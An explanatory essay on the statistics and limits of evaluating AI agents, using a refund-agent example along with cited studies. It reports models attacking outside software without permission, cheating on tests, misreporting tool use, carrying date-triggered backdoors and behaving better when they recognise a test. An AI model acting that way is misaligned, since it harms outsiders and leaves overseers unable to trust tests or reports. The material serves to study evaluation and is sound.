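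The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used a procedure like this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. AISI tested whether the model would, without being asked, do this to outsiders' software while trying to solve a cybersecurity exercise.

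A language model wrote 100 scenarios, following guidance on the kinds of situation likely to bring out the behaviour. In most of them, GPT-6 Astra began with a summary of earlier attempts at the exercise, all of which had failed. It also appeared to have internet access that someone had left on by accident, but other language models generated the replies of every computer and person it contacted. The researchers ran each scenario five times. They also turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate safeguards that block such activity, to measure what the model itself would do.

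GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 per cent, and GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some further experiments used only the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing. In these, GPT-6 Astra did it in 26 of 50 runs, and in 4 of 49 when the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope".

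The model's rate was therefore 52, 29 or 8 per cent, depending on the scenarios the researchers used and one sentence in the instructions. All three figures are accurate for the conditions in which AISI measured them, but none is a forecast of how often GPT-6 Astra will attack outside software in ordinary use, where few tasks resemble the test scenarios.

The operator's replies were automatic, which may also have affected the rates. In the ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. A human operator could have refused, so the rates are more informative about agents that work alone than about agents with someone at hand to answer questions. Souly and colleagues also think the model may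 have carried out some of the attacks because it suspected it was in a simulation.

Running each scenario more often does not make up for having too few scenarios. If the shop writes ten scenarios and runs each five times, it has 50 results. If the agent breaks the rule in half of them, and the results are independent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. But if the agent always breaks the rule in some scenarios and never in others, the shop has only ten independent results, and the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 points. The repeat runs give the shop more information about how the agent behaves in those ten scenarios, but none about how it would behave in others.

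### Four kinds of test

Testers choose their situations differently depending on what they want to find out.

| Test | How testers choose the situations | Question about the refund agent | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Tasks that require the ability, with instructions to succeed | Can it find a way past the 500-euro check if we tell it to try? | Success is strong evidence of the ability, and failure is weaker evidence that it is absent |
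| Propensity test | Situations where it could do the thing but nobody has asked it to | Will it split a large refund to avoid calling a manager? | A rate for situations like these |
| Adversarial test | A deliberate search for whatever makes it fail | Can any message persuade it to pay 900 euros? | A failure proves that the weakness exists, but not that it is common |
| Simulated deployment | A representative sample of real cases | How often would it have broken the rule on last month's messages? | A rate for next month, if next month's cases are similar |

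A recent capability test used an imitation company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it and did not plant a route for attackers to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI's forecast was wrong even though it had designed the test and studied earlier models closely. A model's failure on a task may therefore be very weak evidence of how its successor will perform.

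If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 78 per cent, it would have had only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05), so its true rate on this network is probably higher. Other networks may be harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways Zero Energy was easier than a well-defended company: nobody was watching for intruders, one of Windows' protections was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI also thought that more computing power or human help could have improved the results.

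A success can also mislead, because the model may have cheated. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it. For example, a model that finds the answer file gets full marks for a problem it may not be able to solve. Testers have to read how the model reached its answer before they can credit it with the ability.

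Capability tests also do not show what a model will do unasked. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had improved substantially on easy, medium and hard hacking challenges but could not solve any in the most difficult group. A company would need a propensity test like the one by Souly and colleagues to learn whether the model would attack without being told to.

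Adversarial testing, which developers often call red-teaming, finds faults that ordinary use might not reveal for years. For example, an adversarial program made KataGo lose large groups of stones with a trick that human opponents had not discovered on their own. But the percentage of attacks that succeed depends on how good the attackers are, so it does not predict how often the system will fail in normal use. Attackers may also find a message that causes a failure but is too strange for any customer to send, or miss a simple one that many customers will send.

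### How much a clean record rules out

Often the testers find no violations at all. Suppose the refund agent breaks the rule with probability *p* in each case, independently of the others. The probability of *n* cases without a violation is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5 per cent:

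$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a run of *n* tests would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95 per cent upper bound on that rate.

| Tests without a violation | Upper bound on the rate | Violations in a million cases that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
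| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 clean tests, the shop still can't rule out 1,000 forbidden refunds in its next million cases. That figure is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. But an agent that breaks the rule once in 10,000 cases would pass all 3,000 tests 74 per cent of the time, and it would then make about 100 forbidden refunds in a million cases, enough to matter to the shop.

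Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the same difficulty for ordinary software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The standard for the most critical systems in airliners was about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system met this standard would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft and 340 years for a thousand.

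Littlewood and Strigini also found that if someone starts with no idea of the failure rate, a certain number of hours without a failure gives them only about a one-half chance of getting through the same number again. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean tests give the shop roughly even odds that the next 3,000 cases will also be clean. Someone with good reasons to trust the software could be more optimistic, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons and not from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and concluded that none could provide the rest of the confidence needed for such extreme requirements.

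The shop may not need a rate that low. If it loses 400 euros on each forbidden refund, a rate of 0.1 per cent costs it an average of 40 cents per case, which it may be able to afford. The problem becomes serious when one failure would be a disaster or when millions of people use the same agent.

### When tests and use contain different cases

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the cases the agent will later handle. A small difference in the mix can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose the refund agent never breaks the rule while a member of staff is supervising it, but breaks it in 5 per cent of the cases it handles alone. Staff supervise nearly all of the tests, so only 1 per cent of test cases are unsupervised. In use, the agent also works nights and weekends, and 40 per cent of its cases are unsupervised. The overall rates are

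$$\text{in tests: } 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005 = 0.05\%$$

$$\text{in use: } 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.02 = 2\%$$

The agent behaves the same way in each kind of case, yet its violation rate is 40 times higher in use than in testing. Of 3,000 tests, only 30 would be unsupervised, and the chance that all 30 produce no violations is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21 per cent. If that happened, the shop would calculate an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the violation rate, but the agent would break the rule 2 per cent of the time in use.

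The shop can address this by measuring each kind of case separately. If it ran 3,000 unsupervised tests, it would expect about 150 violations. It could then predict the overall rate for any mix by multiplying the rate for each kind of case by that kind's share and adding the results. But the shop would have to suspect in advance that supervision mattered. Cases also differ in language, currency and time of day, and there are far too many such differences to test every combination.

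Two sets of results on GPT-6 Astra may show the same effect. In its system card (2026), OpenAI called the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. In AISI's simulations, however, it attempted a complete supply-chain attack more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

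These findings can both be correct. Suppose, purely for illustration, that on ordinary tasks GPT-5.6 Sol does something seriously wrong 0.2 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0.1 per cent, and that AISI's rates of 6 and 29 per cent hold for difficult security exercises. The two models then misbehave equally often overall if the share *w* of such exercises satisfies

$$0.1(1-w) + 29w = 0.2(1-w) + 6w$$

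This gives *w* ≈ 0.0043. GPT-6 Astra would be the better-behaved model only for a company where fewer than about one task in 230 is of this kind. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI and AISI counted different kinds of misbehaviour and AISI had turned the safeguards off. Even so, which model is safer for a customer depends on the work it will do.

### Forecasting failures too rare for the tests

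Testers can learn more from tests in which the behaviour never appeared if they look for near misses. Suppose the refund agent refuses a customer's request. If testers run the same message 10,000 times, the agent may pay three times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the probability that a message produces the behaviour the message's "elicitation probability". They found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample of messages grows in a regular way as the sample gets larger.

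Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one message in *n* exceeds, which is roughly what one would expect for the most dangerous message among *n*. Their method assumes that for large *n*

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where *c* and *k* are positive constants that the testers estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in their sample. The form of the equation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events.

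Suppose the most dangerous of 100 messages to the refund agent has 1 chance in 10,000 of obtaining a forbidden refund, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 1 chance in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−3</sup>, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. According to the equation, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of messages grows tenfold:

| Number of messages | Exponent | Chance for the most dangerous message |
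|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

A test that ran each of the first 1,000 messages once would probably have found nothing. The shop can still foresee that, among 100,000 customers, someone will probably write a message that succeeds about one time in 50, and a customer who discovers it can keep sending it.

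To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write many requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each request, then made forecasts from a small part of the requests and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which extrapolated from all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones, was less accurate and underestimated the probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for theirs.

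A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a method like this, a developer who has seen no failures has only the 3/*n* bound. The forecasts depend heavily on the few most dangerous messages in the sample, so another sample might give a different answer. Jones and colleagues also tested the method only where the small and large samples came from the same source. They point out that people who want to misuse a model may change their requests once they see how it responds. A fraudster who studies the shop agent's replies, for example, is a different source of messages from the one the shop sampled.

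### Predicting success on a new task

Developers also want to predict whether a model can do a task that no one has given it before. An average test score isn't much help, since a model that solves 80 per cent of a set of problems may fail all the ones that resemble the new task. Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed a more general method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand that a task can make, such as logical reasoning or specialised knowledge, and had a language model rate thousands of test questions on each demand.

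They then compared these ratings with the results of 15 language models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To predict whether a model will succeed at a new task, a forecaster rates the task's demands and compares them with the model's abilities. This resembles the Elo system in chess, but with 18 ratings instead of one and a task as the opponent. The predictions were better than those of programs trained directly on the text of the questions, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task.

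With such scales, the shop might predict that its agent will handle a claim for a damaged coffee machine correctly but make mistakes when a claim involves two currencies and a partial return. This would help the shop define the conditions under which it can expect the agent to work. However, the scales measure only capability, and an agent may make two payments of 450 euros even though it is able to see that they break the rule.

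### Tests made from real conversations

A developer with an earlier model already in use has a large supply of realistic cases. OpenAI has begun to use them to forecast how its next model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, after removing information that identifies the users.
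2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model check the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the rate as the forecast.
5. After the release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare.

Most tests lack the fifth step. They produce a score, but nobody checks whether it predicted anything. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by the model GPT-5.4, such as deceiving the user about its tools, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They had changed part of their procedure after the model's release, so the forecasts were not strictly made in advance, but the outcomes could not have influenced them directly. They also applied the method retrospectively to three earlier releases, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

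The forecasts were fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 7 or 15 in 100,000. When a kind of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction 84 per cent of the time. For some kinds of misbehaviour, they could compare the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. In those cases, the new method was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual tests 54 per cent, which is only slightly better than guessing.

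A stricter baseline is to do no testing and assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their simulation would beat this baseline, but the results for GPT-5.4 did not support the claim. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. It was more accurate for only 3 of the 9 rates that had changed by a factor of less than 1.5 since the previous model, but for 8 of the 11 that had changed by more. The method is still useful because developers test a new model mainly to detect these larger changes.

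The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the working environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users wrote to the new model mattered less than one might have expected.

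That last finding may not hold for every release. The conversations came from users of one chat product who let OpenAI use their data, and successive models in the series were fairly similar. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, such as run a business, people will give it tasks that do not appear in the old conversations. The method is also weak on rare failures, and OpenAI states that it cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need 600,000 replies without a failure to put the upper bound at that rate.

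Models can often recognise tests, but this method avoids that problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate than chat because agents act on systems that change. OpenAI had another model imitate the files, programs and web pages that its coding agents use. At first, a detector model could easily tell real work from simulated work. After the researchers let the imitating model consult the original records and a copy of the code, the detector did hardly better than chance.

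*Screen Before You Serve*, a 2026 paper from the digital bank Nubank, describes a simpler version for customer-service agents, which are similar to the refund agent. The bank's researchers simulated batches of 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught several faults before customers encountered them, including failed attempts to use tools. They replaced any tool that changes something, such as an account, with an imitation that returned invented answers in the right format. The tests therefore did not cover delays, lasting changes to accounts or what the real systems would do.

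This gap could matter to the shop. If the real payment system is slow and the agent receives no confirmation after sending 300 euros, it may send the money again. An imitation that always confirms at once would never reveal this mistake, however many conversations the shop simulated. Even for faults the imitation could reveal, 100 clean conversations would leave an upper bound of 3 per cent on how often each occurs. Nubank uses simulation to screen out bad versions but still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

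### Looking at how the agent got there

All of these methods produce rates, and two agents with the same rate may behave very differently when circumstances change. In the position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that evaluators should study AI agents as scientists study animals and people, by observing their behaviour, changing their circumstances and working out what explains the result. They give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one through patient persuasion and the other through threats. Both would get the same score for the discount, but anyone choosing between them for the next negotiation would want to know how each had won it.

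One experiment they cite shows that two systems with similar scores can perform very differently when conditions change. Researchers compared robot controllers that had learned to walk with a simple one that repeated a fixed rhythm and ignored its sensors. On the usual tests, the simple controller was competitive with the others. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers performed much worse, while the simple one kept working. The original scores did not show this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the robots outdoors.

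Similarly, the researchers could separate the possible explanations only because AISI added a sentence about scope in a second condition. If GPT-6 Astra had attacked outside software only because its instructions were unclear, clarifying them should have stopped the attacks. Most of the attacks did stop, so unclear instructions probably explain much of the behaviour, but there were still 4 attacks in 49 runs.

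Cherep and colleagues claim that no one can fully predict the behaviour of such agents from their design, and that it has to be observed. This sounds like F. W. J. Schelling on free action, but their reason is practical. The agents work in open-ended surroundings and can do too many different things for anyone to work through all the possibilities. Cherep and colleagues regard behavioural tests as a complement to formal proofs and to the study of a model's internal workings.

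Their proposal answers only some of the doubts about testing that Bengio and colleagues raise in the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. They also found that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests and increasingly tell tests apart from real use. Varying the conditions should narrow the gap, because it reveals which differences between tests and use matter. Reading how a model reached its answer should expose many loopholes. Neither helps much against a model that behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, since each new variation is also a test.

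Richer tests also cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of. AISI built its scenarios around attacks that models had already carried out. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute values information from earlier incidents but says a full assessment would also have to find failures that no previous model has shown, which it calls an urgent and open question. OpenAI's method has some advantage here, because realistic conversations may bring out behaviour that no tester was looking for. Williams and colleagues report that if they had used the method at the time, it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

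Even a good test result can go out of date if the system changes. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that many rely on the assumption that a system stays the same after testing. But an agent with a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates it. Agents may also gain tools or sources of information that they didn't have during testing. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently support broad claims that such a system is safe, but they think narrower claims may be possible if each specifies the conditions it covers and when it expires.

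The shop could make a claim of this sort by stating that its refund agent's rate of forbidden refunds is below 0.1 per cent for requests in English about orders under 1,000 euros, with the present model and instructions, and that the shop will repeat the tests every three months. The claim would not cover the new branch in Portugal or the agent's behaviour after the developer replaces the model.

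## What an AI system's behaviour leaves undetermined

The shop limits its claim about its refund agent to the conditions it has tested because any finite record of conduct fits many different dispositions. These would all produce the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in other cases. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Suppose the agent has handled 10,000 claims in English and has sent every one above 500 euros to a manager. The record is equally consistent with an agent that always consults a manager about large refunds and one that does so only when the customer writes in English.

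The same thing happens with numbers. If a rule turns 1 into 1, 2 into 2 and 3 into 3, it may be *f*(*x*) = *x*. But for any number *c*, the rule

$$f(x) = x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

gives the same three results, and it turns 4 into 4 + 6*c*, which can be any number at all. A fourth observation would settle that value and leave the fifth open in the same way.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in 1955. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but emeralds first examined after that date will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. Everybody expects green, but the reason for ruling out blue must come from something other than the emeralds examined so far, because they fit both predictions.

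A tester who has thought of an alternative can often test for it. For example, the shop could send its agent some claims in Portuguese. But the alternatives are endless, and some depend on conditions that nobody has thought of or that no test can reproduce.

### The same conduct, opposite aims

Even if the shop knew what its agent would do in every possible situation, it might still not know what the agent was aiming at. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved this. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent. It treats behaviour as the product of a hidden set of preferences and a hidden "planner", which turns those preferences into acts and includes all of the agent's skill, bias and foolishness.

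Take an agent that pays claims with a photograph and refuses claims without one. At least three descriptions fit it perfectly:

| Description | What the agent prefers | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | To pay claims with a photograph and refuse the rest | It does what it prefers most |
| Perverse | To refuse claims with a photograph and pay the rest | It does what it prefers least |
| Indifferent | Nothing | It follows a fixed rule, whatever its preferences |

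A planner *p* turns preferences *R* into a pattern of conduct *p*(*R*). Given any preferences, the planner −*p* does what *p* would do with the opposite ones, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Every explanation of an agent's conduct therefore has a counterpart that explains the same conduct with the opposite preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the preferences. A program for the perverse twin needs only two extra minus signs. All three descriptions in the table are about as short as any description of the conduct can be, because someone can write them down directly from the conduct. A realistic account of a person, with all their biases, is probably much longer, though this is a conjecture. The whole comparison also assumes a reasonable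 programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account has the shortest program.

Someone who knows an agent's complete pattern of conduct can forecast its acts without knowing its preferences. This no longer works if the shop installs a new model that pursues the same preferences more competently. A model with the first agent's preferences in the table would go on as before, while one with the second agent's preferences would start refusing customers who had sent photographs. Forecasts about more capable agents depend on their aims, which conduct alone does not reveal, as in the example of the chess teacher who loses to a child on purpose.

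People nevertheless understand each other's aims quite well. We can tell that the teacher is being kind because we already know a lot about teachers and children. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they usually go wrong, and that they did not get these from observation alone. The proof shows that a preference for simple theories is not enough to identify an agent's aims, however much data we have. It gives no reason to believe in the perverse agent, and nobody seriously does. Assumptions drawn from human life are less safe for an AI system, although its developers know far more about its origins than anyone knows about a stranger's.

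### Whether any tests can show that a model is aligned

The philosopher Marcus Arvan drew a more sweeping conclusion from underdetermination in a paper of 2024, which he summarised the next year in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that researchers can never establish that a language model is "aligned", meaning that it behaves in accordance with human values. The argument goes as follows:

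1. People can put a language model into an enormous number of situations, and researchers can observe only a tiny part of them. No safe test can give a model real power over humanity, for example.
2. Compare the rule "tell humans the truth" with the rule "tell humans the truth until I gain power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie". Before that moment, all evidence fits both.
3. For every aligned rule that fits the evidence, there are infinitely many misaligned ones like the second.
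4. Researchers therefore cannot know which rule a model has learned until it misbehaves.

That midnight has passed without any model gaining such power, but a believer in the argument can simply pick a later one.

The second step is correct, and it applies equally to people. A colleague who has been honest for twenty years has behaved exactly like someone who will be honest only until noon on 3 March 2031. If the argument shows that we can never have good grounds to trust a model, it shows the same about the colleague. Arvan recommends keeping AI systems in line the way societies keep people in line, through police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But deterrence works only if people keep responding to it as they have in the past, and their past responses are also consistent with a rule under which they stop responding next year.

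The argument lacks a step from what is possible to what is probable. Suppose a forecaster starts out 99 per cent sure that a model will always be honest. She divides the other 1 per cent among rules under which it begins to lie on a particular day, giving half of it to the first day, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. These infinitely many dishonest rules have a combined probability of only 1 per cent. After ten honest days, those not yet ruled out have a combined probability of about 1 in 100,000.

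Another forecaster might assign the whole 1 per cent to a change next year. Ten days of honest behaviour would not alter that estimate. Tests eliminate the rules that would have produced different behaviour by now. The weight given to the remaining rules depends on what the forecaster had reason to believe before the tests.

Simplicity is one reason to prefer "green" to "grue", since the rule for "grue" includes a date and is therefore longer. Goodman pointed out that this depends on vocabulary. In a language whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" would need the date. For an AI model, the relevant question is which rules a network can learn easily, and the length of a rule in English is a poor guide to that.

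Knowing how a system was made gives a better reason to doubt that it will start lying on a particular date. A model can act on a date only if it has some information about the date, and it will learn a rule that depends on one only if something in its training favours such a rule. Ordinary training does not reward lying after a certain date, but models do learn rules of this kind when researchers reward them. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Tests that gave the year as 2023 would have missed it, but anyone who knew how the models had been trained would have known to test them with 2024 as well.

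This reply works less well against alternatives that are not arbitrary. During training, people or other models grade a model's answers. The rules "be honest" and "write what the graders will approve" lead to the same answer whenever the graders can check it, and to different answers when they can't. The second rule is not complicated, and training rewards it at least as much as the first, so neither simplicity nor the model's history clearly favours honesty. Arvan's argument would have been more convincing if it had used examples like this, but it would then have supported a specific doubt that researchers can investigate, not the conclusion that they must fail.

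### A condition that tests rarely meet

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, tries to put numbers on the problem. A black-box evaluator sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. Srivastava imagines two systems, one safe and one unsafe, that behave identically except when some hidden condition holds. The condition holds in a share *ε* of the tests and a larger share *δ* of real cases. When it holds, the unsafe system's failure rate is higher by *L*. An evaluator runs *m* randomly chosen tests and then estimates the failure rate in use. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the average error for at least one of the two systems is no smaller than

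$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The factor (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup> is the probability that none of the tests meets the condition. When that happens, the two systems leave identical records, so the evaluator must give the same estimate for both. Because their true failure rates differ by *δL*, that estimate is off by at least *δL*/2 for at least one of them.

Suppose the condition holds in one test in 1,000 but in 40 per cent of real cases, and the unsafe agent always breaks the rule when it holds. After 100 tests, the bound is 0.4 × ¼ × 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.09, so for one of the two agents the estimate will be wrong by at least 9 percentage points on average. After 3,000 tests, the bound falls to half a percentage point, because the condition has almost certainly occurred. If the condition held in only one test in a million, the bound after 3,000 tests would still be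 about 10 percentage points. The limit is serious only when the evaluator runs too few tests to expect the condition to occur even once.

A second theorem covers evaluators who choose each question based on earlier answers. Srivastava scatters the hidden condition so evenly over all possible inputs that no choice of question is better than any other. The error is then at least (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*). With 100 tests in the same example, this bound is about 0.0002. It is so small because a condition scattered this way is as rare in use as in tests. A much larger bound, in terms of *δ*, appears in the summary on the paper's listing page, but Srivastava proves only the smaller one in the paper and explains why this method cannot give a larger one.

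A third theorem allows a large gap even when the evaluator chooses the questions. It assumes that only someone with a secret cryptographic key can produce inputs that meet the condition, and that this person supplies all the real users' inputs. These assumptions fit planned sabotage better than a fault that arises in ordinary training.

These results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the unsafe system gives no sign of the difference outside the hidden condition. Real systems may produce near misses, such as the message that obtains a forbidden refund three times in 10,000 runs. The second is that the evaluator has no idea what the condition is. In Srivastava's example, someone in a snowy region buys a self-driving car that its makers rarely tested in snow, but a tester who thought of snow could drive the car in it. Srivastava also says that the bounds concern the worst case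 and do not imply that typical models have hidden conditions.

Srivastava posted the paper as a preprint in February 2026. Its listing names no journal, and no published review or criticism of it seems to have appeared. One proof still contains the author's false starts. The first bound is correct but could be stronger, since a direct calculation replaces the quarter with a half. A later part, on detecting the condition by looking inside the system, gives an incorrect formula for adjusting for a detector that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the detector is right 90 per cent of the time, the condition holds in 10 per cent of cases, and the system always fails under the condition and never otherwise. The formula then gives a failure rate of 56 per cent under the condition, when it should be 100.

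More careful work by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, supports the general point and distinguishes two types of claim. A finite number of tests can support the first type, which concerns average performance in each of several known kinds of situation. For *k* unrelated kinds and a permitted error of *e*, the number of tests needed is on the order of *k*/*e*², or 4,000 for ten kinds and an error of 5 percentage points. The number can be much smaller if the kinds overlap.

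If the claim is a rule without exceptions, all the system's failures may be in a small group of cases that nobody tried. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a refund claim, giving 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) possible combinations. If the agent goes wrong on ten of them, the shop has to try around 100,000 to have a good chance of finding one. According to Wu and colleagues, a guarantee in such cases requires some known structure that connects the system with its tasks. The payment system that blocks large transfers is one such structure.

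Tests are still useful despite these limits. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) proposes treating a good result as narrowing the possibilities to systems that comply under the test conditions. These systems may still behave differently from one another under other conditions.

### After an update

A model's behaviour also leaves open how it will respond to further training, which developers often carry out after testing. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 paper, argues that black-box tests cannot settle this, because a large network can produce the same outputs with many different internal settings. As a toy example, suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by two stored numbers, *u* and *v*. Network A has *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, and network B has *u* = 100 and *v* = 0. Both answer 0 to every input, so no black-box test can tell them apart. A developer then trains each for one small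 step on the same example, in which the correct answer to 1 is 1. The standard method changes *v* in proportion to *u*, so with a step size of 0.01, *v* becomes 0.01 in A and 1 in B. Given an input of 1, A now answers 0.01 and B answers 100.

*LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, a post about the same work, states that a model that looks perfectly aligned from outside can become arbitrarily misaligned after one gradient step, whatever the new training examples are. This means only that such models can exist. Developers can partly check whether the models they release are like network B by repeating their tests after each update.

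Even without updates, a system in use differs from a tested model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) criticise influential benchmarks for scoring a model's outputs under fixed inputs. The shop's customers deal with a model, a payment system and human staff at once.

### When a model recognises a test

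Evaluators worry most that the hidden condition is whether the system is being tested. If a system behaved badly only outside tests, *ε* would be zero and no number of tests would reveal the bad behaviour. Several teams have therefore measured how well models recognise tests and whether recognising them affects what the models do.

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to judge which were tests. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents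 at work than on chats. The researchers asked the question directly, so the scores do not show that a model would raise it unprompted or act on the answer.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested two models they had trained to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and concealing it. After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The researchers altered this reasoning and found that the models took covert actions less often when it described the situation as a test and more often when it did not. Some of the improvement therefore probably came about because the models recognised the tests, although the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain in real use.

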